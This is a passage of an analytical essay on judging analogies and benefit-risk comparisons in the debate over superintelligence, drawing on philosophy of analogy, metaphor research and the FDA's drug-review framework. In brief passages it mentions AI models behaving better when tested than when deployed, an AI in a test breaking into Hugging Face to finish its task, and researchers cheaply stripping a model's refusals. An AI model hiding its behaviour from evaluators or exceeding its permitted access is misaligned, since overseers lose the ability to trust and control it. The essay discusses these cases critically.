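Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, set out her test in a 1966 book on scientific models. She put the source and the target in two columns and sorted their features into known likenesses, known differences and features still open. Hinton's comparison with drugs looks like this in her layout:

| | New drug | New AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Known likeness | The maker profits from an early sale | The maker profits from an early release |
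| Known likeness | Some harms are permanent | Some harms would be permanent |
| Known likeness | Lawsuits come after the harm | Lawsuits come after the harm |
| Known difference | A molecule acts the same way in a trial | A model may behave better in a test |
| Open | Trials reveal many serious harms | Nobody knows how many serious harms tests would reveal |
| Conclusion | Approval before sale saves lives | Approval before release would save lives |

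Hesse set three requirements for an argument by analogy. The two things being compared must be observably alike in some way. Within the source, the thing being argued from, the shared features must be causally linked to the conclusion. No feature essential to that link can be among the known differences between the two. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions her example of sound and light, in which the corresponding parts are alike and the features of each are causally connected to one another.

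The causal requirement, that a similarity must help explain the outcome, matters most. Drugs and frontier models both cost a lot to develop, but that isn't why drug approval saves lives, so it adds nothing to Hinton's case. Permanent harm and late lawsuits do help explain why approval saves lives, because they are why compensation couldn't have protected the thalidomide babies. They support the claim that AI companies shouldn't release models first and face the courts afterwards.

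It is less certain that an approval system for AI would work. Physicists once explained the flow of heat by analogy with the flow of a fluid. On Hesse's account, the analogy became unacceptable when they learned that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. Drug approval saves lives because trials expose harm. If an AI model hides its worst behaviour during tests, the analogy with drug approval is weakened in a similar way, though not destroyed, because testers can still catch some failures.

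Bartha considers all three requirements too strict. Mathematicians reason well by analogy about things that have no observable features. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve likenesses between lightning and laboratory electricity, including their colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell, and guessed that lightning too would be attracted to metal points. He was right, although he knew of no cause connecting those likenesses to the attraction. Bartha also objects that no difference is essential in itself, because its importance depends on the claim being made. A model's ability to recognise a test matters greatly to the claim that approval would work, but hardly at all to the claim that lawsuits come too late.

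### Gentner on relations

The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983 that a good analogy matches relations rather than surface features. A feature belongs to one thing (the pill is white), while a relation connects two or more (the pill prevents the disease). Some relations connect other relations, as when a disease's progress gives a patient a reason to accept a risk. Gentner prefers the analogy that matches the largest system of connected relations, and her group wrote a computer program that scores analogies this way.

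By this standard, Russian roulette is a weak analogy for building superintelligence. The player's odds of dying resemble some estimates of the risk from AI, but this is only a surface similarity. Bostrom's heart patient is a better analogy because her disease, the operation and the option of waiting all affect one another, and each of these relations has a counterpart in his account of launching superintelligence.

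A well-connected analogy can still be false. In Bartha's example, some scientists take the microbes living in frozen Antarctic lakes as a hint that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is freezing, so it is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was. The argument for life on Mars today is therefore stronger under Gentner's principle than the argument for life on ancient Mars. But cold makes life less likely, so the extra similarity should weaken the argument.

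Bostrom's patient analogy has a similar weakness. It depends entirely on one relation, that the patient dies if nobody operates, which holds for individuals but not for humanity as a whole. Adding a surgeon, an operating table and a recovery room to the comparison would raise its score without fixing that weakness.

### Bartha on carrying the link across

Under Bartha's own test, the speaker must first state exactly what connects the shared features to the conclusion in the source. A critic then asks whether the same connection could hold in the target. A difference between the two matters only if it breaks that connection.

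He illustrates this with geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area, so one might guess that of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. The useful way to assess this guess is to list what the proof about rectangles relies on and check whether any of it is missing in three dimensions, rather than to count the ways boxes resemble rectangles.

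Applying Bartha's test changes the story of the delayed cure. In the drug lag, delay led to deaths because a working medicine already existed. That connection can't carry over to superintelligence, which hasn't yet cured anyone. An opponent of a pause has to state a different connection, that research which starts earlier finishes earlier, and it carries over only to cures that have to wait for the AI. The dispute is then about which parts of medical research would stop during a pause, which researchers can investigate, rather than whether AI is like a drug.

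Norton would say that the facts about medical research now support the conclusion by themselves, so the analogy is unnecessary. He has a point. Galileo saw spots of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and inferred mountains because the sun lights up peaks on Earth in the same way. The shared behaviour of light and shadow justified his inference, and other similarities between Earth and the moon would have added nothing. Bartha replies that Norton's approach gives little guidance when nobody is sure what the common fact is, which is the usual situation with AI. His reply seems right, although he is defending his own model in an encyclopedia entry he wrote. His test is also easier for a reader or an interviewer to use than a theory of scoring, because they only have to ask why the claim is true of drugs.

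### Walton's questions

Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher of argument, treated an argument by analogy as a presumption that stands until someone asks a question its defender can't answer. *Argumentation Schemes* (2008), which he wrote with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno, suggests three such questions. Is the claim true of the case the analogy draws on? Are there differences between the two cases that undermine the likeness? Is there another case, also like the one the analogy draws on, in which the claim is false?

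The comparison between AI development and medical research without consent relies on the claim that medical researchers may not put people at risk unless those people agree. This is nearly true, apart from emergency trials. An important difference is that nobody could respect eight billion people's separate answers about whether to launch an AI system.

The question about other cases is harder for critics of the AI companies to answer, because most people accept the risks of roads and compulsory vaccination. The critics can reply that voters authorise those risks, but that changes their complaint from a lack of individual consent to a private company's lack of authority to decide.

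### Machines larger than people

Besides naming another case, a critic can build one that copies the whole argument. If the copy has true premises and an absurd conclusion, the reasoning the two arguments share must be flawed. Logicians call this refutation by parallel case.

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity of power, which they extrapolate from animals to dull humans, clever humans and finally an all-knowing AI. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others. In an October 2026 open letter to Pinker, the blogger Scott Alexander answered with *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a parody that claims to give at least seven arguments that machines will never become larger than humans. One of them applies Pinker's reasoning to size.

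| Pinker on intelligence | The parody on size |
|---|---|
| Every system is good at some problems and not others | Every object is big in some ways and small in others |
| So intelligence is not one quantity that runs from animals through people to AI | So size is not one quantity that runs from microbes through people to elephants |
| So it is confused to speak of AI far more intelligent than people | So it is confused to speak of machines much larger than people |
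| A system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment | No counterpart |

Alexander adds his own examples of things that are hard to call big or small, such as a snake dozens of feet long but a few inches tall, and a bubble with a large surface and almost nothing inside. Yet a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person. He concludes that words like "big" and "intelligent" are ambiguous in close cases but useful in extreme ones.

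A parallel refutes an argument only if it copies every premise the argument needs. The parody copies the step from "good at some things and not others" to "no overall ranking" and shows that it fails. But it has nothing that corresponds to Pinker's last premise, so using it against that premise would only be mockery. A shipyard can make a ship longer without waiting for experimental results, whereas even a very intelligent AI might have to wait years for the results of a cancer trial.

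Refuting an argument also doesn't prove the opposite conclusion, so Alexander offers separate evidence that intelligence in AI behaves somewhat like size. This includes a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which, as he reports it, a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in models' benchmark scores. He also accepts that today's systems are better than people at many things and worse at others, which makes them more like the snake than the cruise ship. He expects future models to be like the cruise ship because each generation has improved on the last. That is an empirical forecast, and a much better subject for debate than the meaning of "intelligence".

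One of Bostrom's critics on LessWrong also used a parallel case, arguing that by his reasoning earlier generations should have staked everything on slim hopes of immortality. Say a medieval woman with 25 years left has a potion that will either kill her or give her 1,400 more years. In Bostrom's now-or-never model, she should drink it if the chance of success is above 25 in 1,400, or about 1.8 per cent. No alchemist had a record that justified even that, so under the model she should not drink it, and the parallel fails. It would work against someone who thought even a tiny chance of a very long life was worth risking death for.

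### Who chooses the comparison?

These tests apply once someone has chosen a comparison. In November 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how to choose one on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky had argued that nothing in history was similar enough to a self-improving AI for analogies to be useful.

In the post "Abstraction, Not Analogy", Hanson answered that likeness depends on the purpose. In a lightning storm, it matters that a hammer is long and conducts electricity. When someone is decorating a wall, its texture and colour matter more, so comparing it with a mask is sensible, though the same comparison would be superficial when packing a toolbox. Hanson therefore thought people should ask which abstraction, or simplified description, gives the most insight into their question. For AI he chose concepts from research on economic growth, and grouped the coming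 of thinking machines with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, each of which had sped up growth.

Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that such groupings are never neutral, because anyone who lists self-improving AI with farming has already made most of the argument that it will behave like farming. He described two ways to predict that Socrates will die after drinking hemlock: noting that other people who drank it died, or knowing that coniine, a chemical in hemlock, disrupts the junction between nerves and muscles. Only someone who knows the mechanism can predict the outcome without having seen a similar case. Hanson answered that thousands of researchers had tested his concepts over decades, so they weren't an arbitrary list of events.

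Medicine has examples that favour Hanson's comparisons and others that favour Yudkowsky's causal story. Thalidomide seemed remarkably safe in adults, but doctors who reasoned from those cases had the wrong evidence for predicting what it would do to a foetus. The doctors who prescribed encainide and flecainide after heart attacks had a plausible mechanism, but a trial proved them wrong. A mechanism is most trustworthy after somebody has checked it against outcomes. With superintelligence there are no outcomes to check, and experts also dispute the mechanism. This is a reason for less confidence on both sides, not for favouring Hanson over Yudkowsky.

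*The Outside View's Domain*, an imagined dialogue, shows how quickly past cases become less useful as the new case differs from them. Someone who has watched many people sleep can expect the next person to sleep for about eight hours. Those observations are less useful for predicting how long a cat will sleep, and of very little use for judging whether death resembles sleep.

A reference class is the group of past cases from which forecasters take a rate. A common complaint in the AI debate is that each side picks the class that suits it. Hinton, for example, chose tobacco and asbestos companies, while GZERO Media chose scares about radio and television. The choice of class can determine the conclusion. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so someone who classes a new AI model with new drugs expects most new models to be unfit for sale, while someone who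 classes it with software updates expects most to be harmless.

Even an honest list of false alarms proves less than it seems. Suppose a sceptic finds 30 past warnings about new technologies, and all 30 were wrong. Dividing three by the number of warnings gives a rough upper limit, so the share that come true is probably below 10 per cent. A chance of extinction near that limit would still be alarming. The estimate also requires the sceptic to have chosen the 30 warnings before checking how they turned out. And the list could never include a correct warning of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

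In his review for LawAI, Maas advises policymakers to stop searching for the correct metaphor and to choose better among several. He suggests that they ask which metaphors are already shaping a discussion, which others could describe the same features, what each one highlights and hides, and which policies and institutions it favours. In his example, people who call data "oil" think about ownership and rivalry between states, while those who call it "sunlight" want to pool it for the public good and worry less about individual privacy.

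*Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* quotes a similar point from Michiel Smit about copyright. If AI is a brain, training it is learning, and copyright holders can't object. If AI is a tool like a paintbrush, its output deserves copyright protection. An AI company could therefore call its model a brain when artists sue over the training data and a tool when its customers want copyright in the pictures they make with it.

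A policymaker who hears the surgery comparison and follows Maas's advice would look for alternatives and soon find the hospital ward, where some patients want to refuse. Looking for alternatives makes it harder for a speaker to win just by speaking first, but the policymaker still needs something like Bartha's test to judge which comparison is better.

### Beasts, viruses and thieves

A comparison that passes all of these tests may still fail to persuade an audience. *Metaphors We Think With*, a 2011 study by Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky, is the best-known evidence that metaphors change minds. Students read a short report on rising crime in an invented city, Addison. Some read that crime was a beast preying on the city and others that it was a virus infecting it, and both groups then read the same statistics. Afterward, the students wrote down what Addison should do.

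In the first experiment, with nearly 500 students, roughly three-quarters of those who read a report describing crime as a beast proposed tougher enforcement, such as more police, compared with a little over half of those who read one describing it as a virus. Very few students thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most pointed to the crime statistics instead. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky moved the metaphor to the end of the report, the effect disappeared, which suggests that the metaphor had worked by changing how people read the facts that followed it.

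In 2014, Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers failed to reproduce the result in four experiments. They improved on the original design by adding a version of the report without either metaphor and, in some experiments, asking people for their views beforehand. Reading about crime moved people towards enforcement, and the metaphor made no difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky responded in 2015 with new experiments in which the metaphors again had an effect, and argued that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first study. At best, the effect is real but depends on the wording, the audience and the year.

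A 2002 meta-analysis by Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard, which combined the results of many studies, found that metaphorical messages were slightly more persuasive than literal ones, with an average correlation of 0.07. If half of all listeners end up agreeing, that corresponds to about 53.5 per cent agreement after a metaphor and 46.5 per cent after plain language. The correlation rose to 0.42 for a single new metaphor that came early in the message and described a subject the audience already knew. Medical comparisons for AI often don't meet the last condition, since people use them to explain superintelligence, which is unfamiliar.

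Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, studied the comparisons for AI that Americans come up with themselves. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked 12,933 people to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". They removed some answers, including those that looked machine-written, and sorted the remaining 11,790 metaphors into 20 groups, first by computer and then by hand. Over the period, the metaphors became 34 per cent more human-like and 41 per cent warmer.

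The metaphors, together with how human, warm and competent they made AI seem, accounted for 21 per cent of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18 per cent of the variation in their willingness to use it. "God", "brain" and "thief" were the most informative, and people who called AI a thief trusted it less. But this doesn't show that the word caused the distrust, because somebody who already distrusts AI is more likely to think of a thief. The question also asked for the best metaphor for how AI works, so it was unlikely to produce comparisons about decisions, such as whether to operate on a patient. Cheng and colleagues overstate the crime research in their background section. They write that the virus metaphor led people to prefer rehabilitation to punishment, but most of the students who read that metaphor in the 2011 study still chose enforcement.

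In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments, with 10,800 people in total, in which they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the larger concern throughout. A headline can therefore raise concern without an analogy.

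Outside the laboratory, the plane comparison spread in a shorter, less accurate version that left out Raskin's detail that the engineers were divided. One example can't show that analogies usually spread this way.

None of these experiments tests a medical analogy for AI, or whether people find a sound analogy more convincing than a faulty one. A researcher could test both by showing one group Bostrom's heart-patient analogy, another the same analogy with a note that not everyone on the ward has consented, and a third the same claims about AI without an analogy. If the note made no difference, the analogy would be persuading people for reasons unrelated to its strength. The researcher would need about 800 people in each group to reliably detect an effect as small as the average Sopory and Dillard found.

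## What should a fair comparison list on each side?

An analogy can pass Bartha's test and still mislead, because the test covers only the connection the speaker chose to state. The plane analogy, for example, leaves out AI's possible benefits, and a comparison can also leave out the harms. One remedy is to require anyone who draws a comparison to name concrete benefits and harms on both sides. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is have proposed versions of this remedy.

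### Kaplan's threats and Bloom's taxis

Andrea Miotti argued in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a Stanford course on AI's social and economic impact, replied a month later in Persuasion with *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. He suggests listing the actual threats to humanity's existence and considering whether advanced AI would help with each. His list includes deadly viruses, an asteroid strike, runaway climate change, and mass starvation after supply chains, power grids or the financial system collapse. He thinks AI might help with all of them, so he finds it much more plausible that AI will save humanity than destroy it.

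The exercise helps correct the plane analogy, in which staying at home carries no risk. But Kaplan leaves AI that escapes human control off his list, because he thinks computers have no goals beyond their instructions. If he is wrong, he has left out the threat that worries Miotti most. The list therefore depends on a separate argument about how AI behaves, and can't replace it.

The most concrete benefit Kaplan cites is safer roads. More than a million people die in traffic accidents each year, and he says self-driving vehicles could reduce the economic and social toll by 80 to 90 per cent. But self-driving taxis already exist without superintelligence, so a ban on superintelligence need not affect them. Kaplan answers that no clear line separates superintelligence from today's systems, and that an effective ban would have to stop all related research and withdraw the leading models. If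 he is right, the list of what a ban would take away should include the benefits of today's AI.

The psychologist Paul Bloom, in *Death by AI*, also published in July 2026, asks how AI compares with the alternatives. He begins with Kit Kat, a popular San Francisco cat that a driverless taxi ran over in October 2025. The New York Times covered the mourning on its front page, though human drivers had recently killed other cats without any press coverage. Bloom thinks that journalists and scientists too often ask whether AI ever does harm. A car buyer needs to know how a Honda Civic's safety record compares with those of other cars, not whether anyone has ever died in one. Patients likewise can't decide whom to consult from a study that counts a chatbot's medical errors but not a doctor's.

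Bloom says people ask the bad question because they give too much weight to vivid cases and are too attached to whatever already exists. The comparison he wants won't necessarily favour AI. In Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend*, he calls this an empirical question and says people would have to respond if chatbots proved much more dangerous than human therapists.

Bloom reverses the situation to counter the attachment to what exists. He imagines a city where all taxis have always been driverless and somebody proposes switching to human drivers, which would cause five more deaths a year. The proposal sounds terrible. The reversal is fair for taxis because both kinds of taxi cause deaths every year. It doesn't work as well for superintelligence, where much of the risk may come at the launch. People who had survived a launch wouldn't want to give up the new medicines, but this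 wouldn't show that the launch had been worth the risk. Bloom is writing about present-day AI and doesn't apply his test to extinction.

Javorsky, the physician who doubts that superintelligence would cure cancer, makes a matching demand of the optimists. She writes that she wants to make sure "we're not taking on risk without benefits". She grants that today's AI already meets real needs in drug development, so she challenges the optimists to show what superintelligence would add. Meeting her demand would also improve Kaplan's list by separating the benefits that need superintelligence from those that don't.

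### The FDA's benefit-risk framework

Drug regulators have a form for listing both sides. In 2012, Congress told the FDA to adopt a structured way to consider a drug's benefits and risks, without changing the legal standard for approval. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) explains the four-row form.

| Row | What reviewers consider |
|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | How severe the disease is, how it progresses and whom it affects |
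| Current treatment options | How well existing treatments work, and which patients they fail |
| Benefit | How large the effect is, how long it lasts and who gets it |
| Risk and risk management | How severe and likely each harm is, whether it is reversible, and how well doctors can predict, prevent or limit it |

For each row, reviewers write the evidence and its uncertainties in the first column and their conclusions and reasons in the second. They then write an overall conclusion about whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA calls this approach "structured, qualitative", and the form has no formula for adding up the rows.

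The first two rows affect how much danger is acceptable in the last one. The FDA may accept more risk and uncertainty when a disease is serious and no good treatment exists. It is likely to be stricter when safer treatments are available, or when a drug is meant to prevent disease in people who may be healthy.

The FDA sometimes considers people who will never be prescribed a drug. For opioid painkillers, it weighs the risks of misuse and accidental exposure for anyone who may get hold of them. When a drug's benefits are modest or vary greatly, and doctors can't easily predict or limit its serious, irreversible side effects, the FDA may also reject it even though some patients would gladly take it.

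### The framework applied to superintelligence

The row on risk needs a source who disagrees with Kaplan, who expects a superintelligence to wait for instructions. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the scientist Michael Nielsen thinks even an obedient one would be dangerous because of the power it would give its users. He imagines a doomsday cult asking for a virus that spreads like measles and is as deadly as Ebola. AI companies train their models to refuse such requests, but Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that for a few hundred dollars he could make an openly available model far more helpful to somebody seeking a pandemic virus.

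| Row | Case for building it | Case against | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom) | Most people alive today are not close to death, and humanity can outlive them | Whether the patient is each person or humanity |
| Current treatments | Without superintelligence, the people alive today are on course to die within decades (Bostrom) | Today's AI already helps with drug development (Javorsky) | How many cures need superintelligence |
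| Benefit | Cures for disease and ageing (Bostrom), and protection from other threats (Persuasion) | Complex biology, poor data and bad incentives limit cures more than a lack of intelligence does (Future of Life Institute) | Drugs that work in animals often prove unsafe in people (Marcus) |
| Risk and risk management | AI has no goals of its own, and governments can regulate how people use it (Persuasion) | AI could give small groups the means to kill billions, and safeguards are easy to remove (Nielsen) | Nobody has launched a superintelligence |

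The top row strongly affects the verdict. If ageing is a fatal disease without a treatment, the FDA's approach supports accepting considerable risk. But a healthy 30-year-old with decades to live is more like someone offered a preventive medicine than like Bostrom's heart patient, and the FDA would probably tolerate much less risk for her.

It also helps to separate evidence from conclusions, as in the case of the break-in at Hugging Face. The day after the news appeared, Kaplan noted that OpenAI had disabled safeguards for the test and told the AI to find complex ways of attacking computer systems. He concluded that the AI had no goals of its own because it completed its task and reported the results. Those facts belong in the first column and his conclusion in the second. A reader can then accept his facts and still conclude that an AI that breaks into another company to complete its task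 is dangerous, whatever its goals.

### Three more rows

The FDA's form suits drugs that people take individually and that officials can withdraw. For AI, three questions that are minor or absent in most drug reviews could decide the outcome, so each needs its own row.

One item to list is who bears the risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to gamble even more. If such people control the launch, making AI safer may simply lead them to launch it sooner. This item should therefore name the people who decide as well as the people who would be harmed.

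A fair comparison should also list whether a mistake can be undone. The FDA mentions reversibility only as one detail among many in its row on risk. Extinction can't be undone, and some of the benefits would also be hard to reverse, because people who depended on AI for food and medicine couldn't easily switch it off.

The remaining row covers the effects of waiting. Kaplan mostly compares advanced AI with a ban, and Bloom compares it with what people use now. Bostrom adds the option of launching later, when the technology is safer. Anyone who fills in this row has to estimate how much safer the technology would become, how long that would take and how many people would die in the meantime.

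### A pill that ends ageing

Suppose a company offers a pill that ends ageing but has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. Somebody who hears only about the risk will refuse it. To include the benefit, assume that people have 40 years left on average without the pill, and let L be the average number of years they have left if it works. Taking it gives 0.9 × L expected years, so it pays if

0.9 × L > 40, or L > 44.4.

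With Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years, the pill gives an average of 1,260 years and looks much better than refusing. With his lower figure of 60 years, the average is 54 years, which is still better than refusing.

Now add an alternative. If everyone waits t years, the company can offer the same pill with only a 1 per cent risk. Meanwhile, people die at a constant rate of 1 in 40 a year, which matches an average of 40 years left. The share still alive after t years is s = e^(−t/40), and the expected number of years for someone alive at the start is

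40 × (1 − s) + 0.99 × L × s.

The first part is the average time people live during the wait, and the second is what they can expect from the safer pill if they survive the wait.

| Choice | Expected years if success gives 1,400 | Expected years if success gives 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Never take the pill | 40 | 40 |
| Take it now | 1,260 | 54 |
| Wait 2 years | 1,320 | 58.5 |
| Wait 5 years | 1,228 | 57.1 |
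| Wait 15 years | 965 | 53.3 |

Setting the formula equal to 0.9 × L gives the longest wait worth accepting. If success gives 1,400 years, s must be at least 1,220/1,346, or 90.6 per cent, and the limit is about 3.9 years. If success gives 60 years, s must be at least 14/19.4, or 72.2 per cent, and the limit is about 13 years. A longer wait is worth accepting for the weaker pill because those who die waiting miss far fewer years of life.

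Each further row can change the answer:

| Row | Change | Longest wait worth accepting, 1,400 years | Longest wait worth accepting, 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.9 years | 13 years |
| Current treatments | Ordinary medicine raises the average time left to 60 years | 6.0 years | Never take the pill |
| Who bears the risk | The person deciding has only 10 years left | 1.0 year | 1.2 years |
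| Whether it can be undone | An antidote saves everyone in half of all failures, now or later | 1.9 years | 5.9 years |
| What waiting would bring | There is only an even chance that the pill gets safer, and people take it either way | 2.0 years | 7.1 years |

Suppose the safer version of the pill that gives 1,400 years is three years away. Before any of the changes in the table, waiting is best, since three years is within the 3.9-year limit. Any one of the last three changes makes it better to take the pill now. Two people who agree that the risk is 10 per cent can therefore reach opposite verdicts if they fill in another row differently.

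The row on who bears the risk matters because everyone has to share one date, like the patients on the hospital ward.

The calculation also leaves out people who aren't born yet. Suppose every life counts equally, however long it lasts, and anyone who dies before getting the pill counts as lost. If we count only people alive today, waiting is worthwhile for up to 3.8 years. If 13 billion people would be born over the next century and we count them too, the limit rises to about 11 years.

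The example uses a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. At the real rate of about 0.76 per cent, the limit for the 1,400-year pill would be about 14 years, or somewhat less because people's risk of dying rises with age.

### Are the extinction argument and the promised cures too vague to list?

Whatever is easy to name is more likely to make the list. Ian Bremmer, who founded GZERO Media, calls the argument that AI will destroy the world "vague". He reports that when somebody pressed Jacob Coxon for specifics, Coxon mentioned making a new virus or taking down critical infrastructure by hacking. Bremmer takes such dangers seriously, but as crises that would kill some people without destroying civilisation. His own examples, such as Iran's reported use of Anthropic's AI to attack American ships, are much easier to list.

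Coxon named two ways that AI could do harm but didn't explain how either would kill everyone. Nielsen goes further by raising objections to his virus scenario and answering them. One objection is that nobody wants to end the world. He replies that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about an apocalypse in the 1990s, and that police found enough sarin in its possession to kill over four million people. Another objection is that such a virus may be impossible. He replies that scientists once accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice, but he admits that nobody knows whether a human virus with every property the cult wants could exist.

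A warning detailed enough to convince every sceptic might also help somebody cause the harm it describes, so a fair standard can't require complete instructions. Nielsen mentions Ted Taylor, an American nuclear weapons designer, who said he knew a way to make a bomb so simple that he didn't want to describe it. Two people developed plausible designs of their own after reading his remarks.

The benefits of superintelligence can be just as vague as the risks. Kaplan writes in Persuasion, "What marvels await I can barely imagine," after complaining that the arguments for doom are unsupported speculation. Amodei predicts cures for most major diseases but can't say what the drugs will be. If vagueness is a reason to remove extinction from the list, it is also a reason to remove most of the promised cures, and the comparison would then cover only today's AI.

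It is better to keep both and say which steps have evidence and which are guesses. Nielsen points out that early in the twentieth century, leading scientists trusted different simple models and so disagreed about whether people could warm the climate. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s. The early warnings were hard to make precise, but they were right. Other vague warnings have turned out to be wrong, so vagueness should lower a reader's confidence in a warning, but it doesn't show that the warning is false.

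### Do the items on a list cancel out?

Kaplan weighs a vaccine designed by AI against a virus designed by AI. Listing the two doesn't show who would win. A group that wants to spread a virus needs only one that works, while defenders have to detect it, test a vaccine and deliver it to billions of people. Nielsen says some simple weapons are very hard to defend against. But defenders usually have far more money and people, and could prepare in advance.

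The length of a list is even less informative. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord roughly estimated the chance that various threats would destroy humanity's prospects within a century. Several of these threats match items on Kaplan's list.

| Threat | Ord's estimate for the next century |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
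| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| AI with the wrong goals | 1 in 10 |

By Ord's estimates, AI that completely removed the first four threats would lower the total risk by about 3.5 percentage points but add 10 points of its own. The total risk would rise, even though AI would remove four threats and add only one. Nearly all of the 3.5 points come from engineered pandemics, so the asteroid makes almost no difference. Ord's figures are judgements, like any p(doom), and Kaplan would reject the one for AI. If that risk were 1 in 100, the sum would favour AI.

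Reviewers using the FDA's form also have to weigh the rows by judgement, so the form doesn't solve this problem. But they must give reasons, which lets an outsider see where the disagreement is. The US government's study of gain-of-function research had a similar limit, because it described the benefits mostly in words.

### Does extinction belong in the same sum?

Some people would object to weighing extinction against a few extra years of life at all. A society that chooses the worse of two cancer drugs can learn from its mistake, but nobody would be left to learn from an AI launch that caused extinction.

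Part of this objection can go into the calculation. Suppose success gives 60 years, and the pill's 10 per cent risk is an average of two possibilities, a three in four chance that it is perfectly safe and a one in four chance that it has a 40 per cent risk of killing everyone. Taking it now gives 54 years on average. A test that showed which pill it was would help only people who hadn't taken it yet. They would take the safe pill and get 60 years, but they would refuse the dangerous one, which gives only 36 years on average, and keep their 40. The average after the test is 55 years, so waiting for the result is better if it takes less than about 2.8 years, even though the pill never gets any safer.

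The sum still treats extinction as a large number of lost years, but some people might think it is a different kind of wrong. To reflect that, a comparison could report irreversible harm separately and demand stronger evidence before accepting any risk of it. The FDA offers a limited precedent, since it is willing to refuse a drug with modest benefits and unpredictable, irreversible side effects. This approach is more workable than refusing to accept any chance of extinction. Nobody could follow that rule strictly because, as Bostrom points out, humanity also faces some risk to its existence without superintelligence.

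### Criteria for a fair comparison

The criteria below apply to both warnings and reassurances. Criteria marked "synthesis" in the table combine several of the arguments above and have no single source.

| Criterion | Source |
|---|---|
| Name the actual threats, and say whether AI would make each one better or worse | Kaplan in Persuasion; the inclusion of AI itself as a threat is synthesis |
| Compare AI with the real alternatives, and not with perfection | Bloom |
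| Show that each benefit is real and that it depends on taking the risk | Javorsky for the first half; the second is synthesis |
| Describe the condition and the existing treatments, and keep evidence, uncertainty and conclusions apart | FDA |
| Include a later and safer attempt among the options | Bostrom |
| Say who bears the risk, who decides and whether a mistake can be undone | Synthesis; the FDA already considers reversibility |
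| Give the likely size of each item, and expect as much detail from promises as from warnings | Synthesis |

A speaker on television can't list everything, but a short comparison can meet most of these criteria. Raskin's plane would come close if it were the only way out of a besieged town and every resident were on board. While the plane waited, a mechanic could make it safer, but shells would kill a few residents each week. Before deciding when to leave, the passengers would ask how heavy the shelling was and how quickly the mechanic worked.
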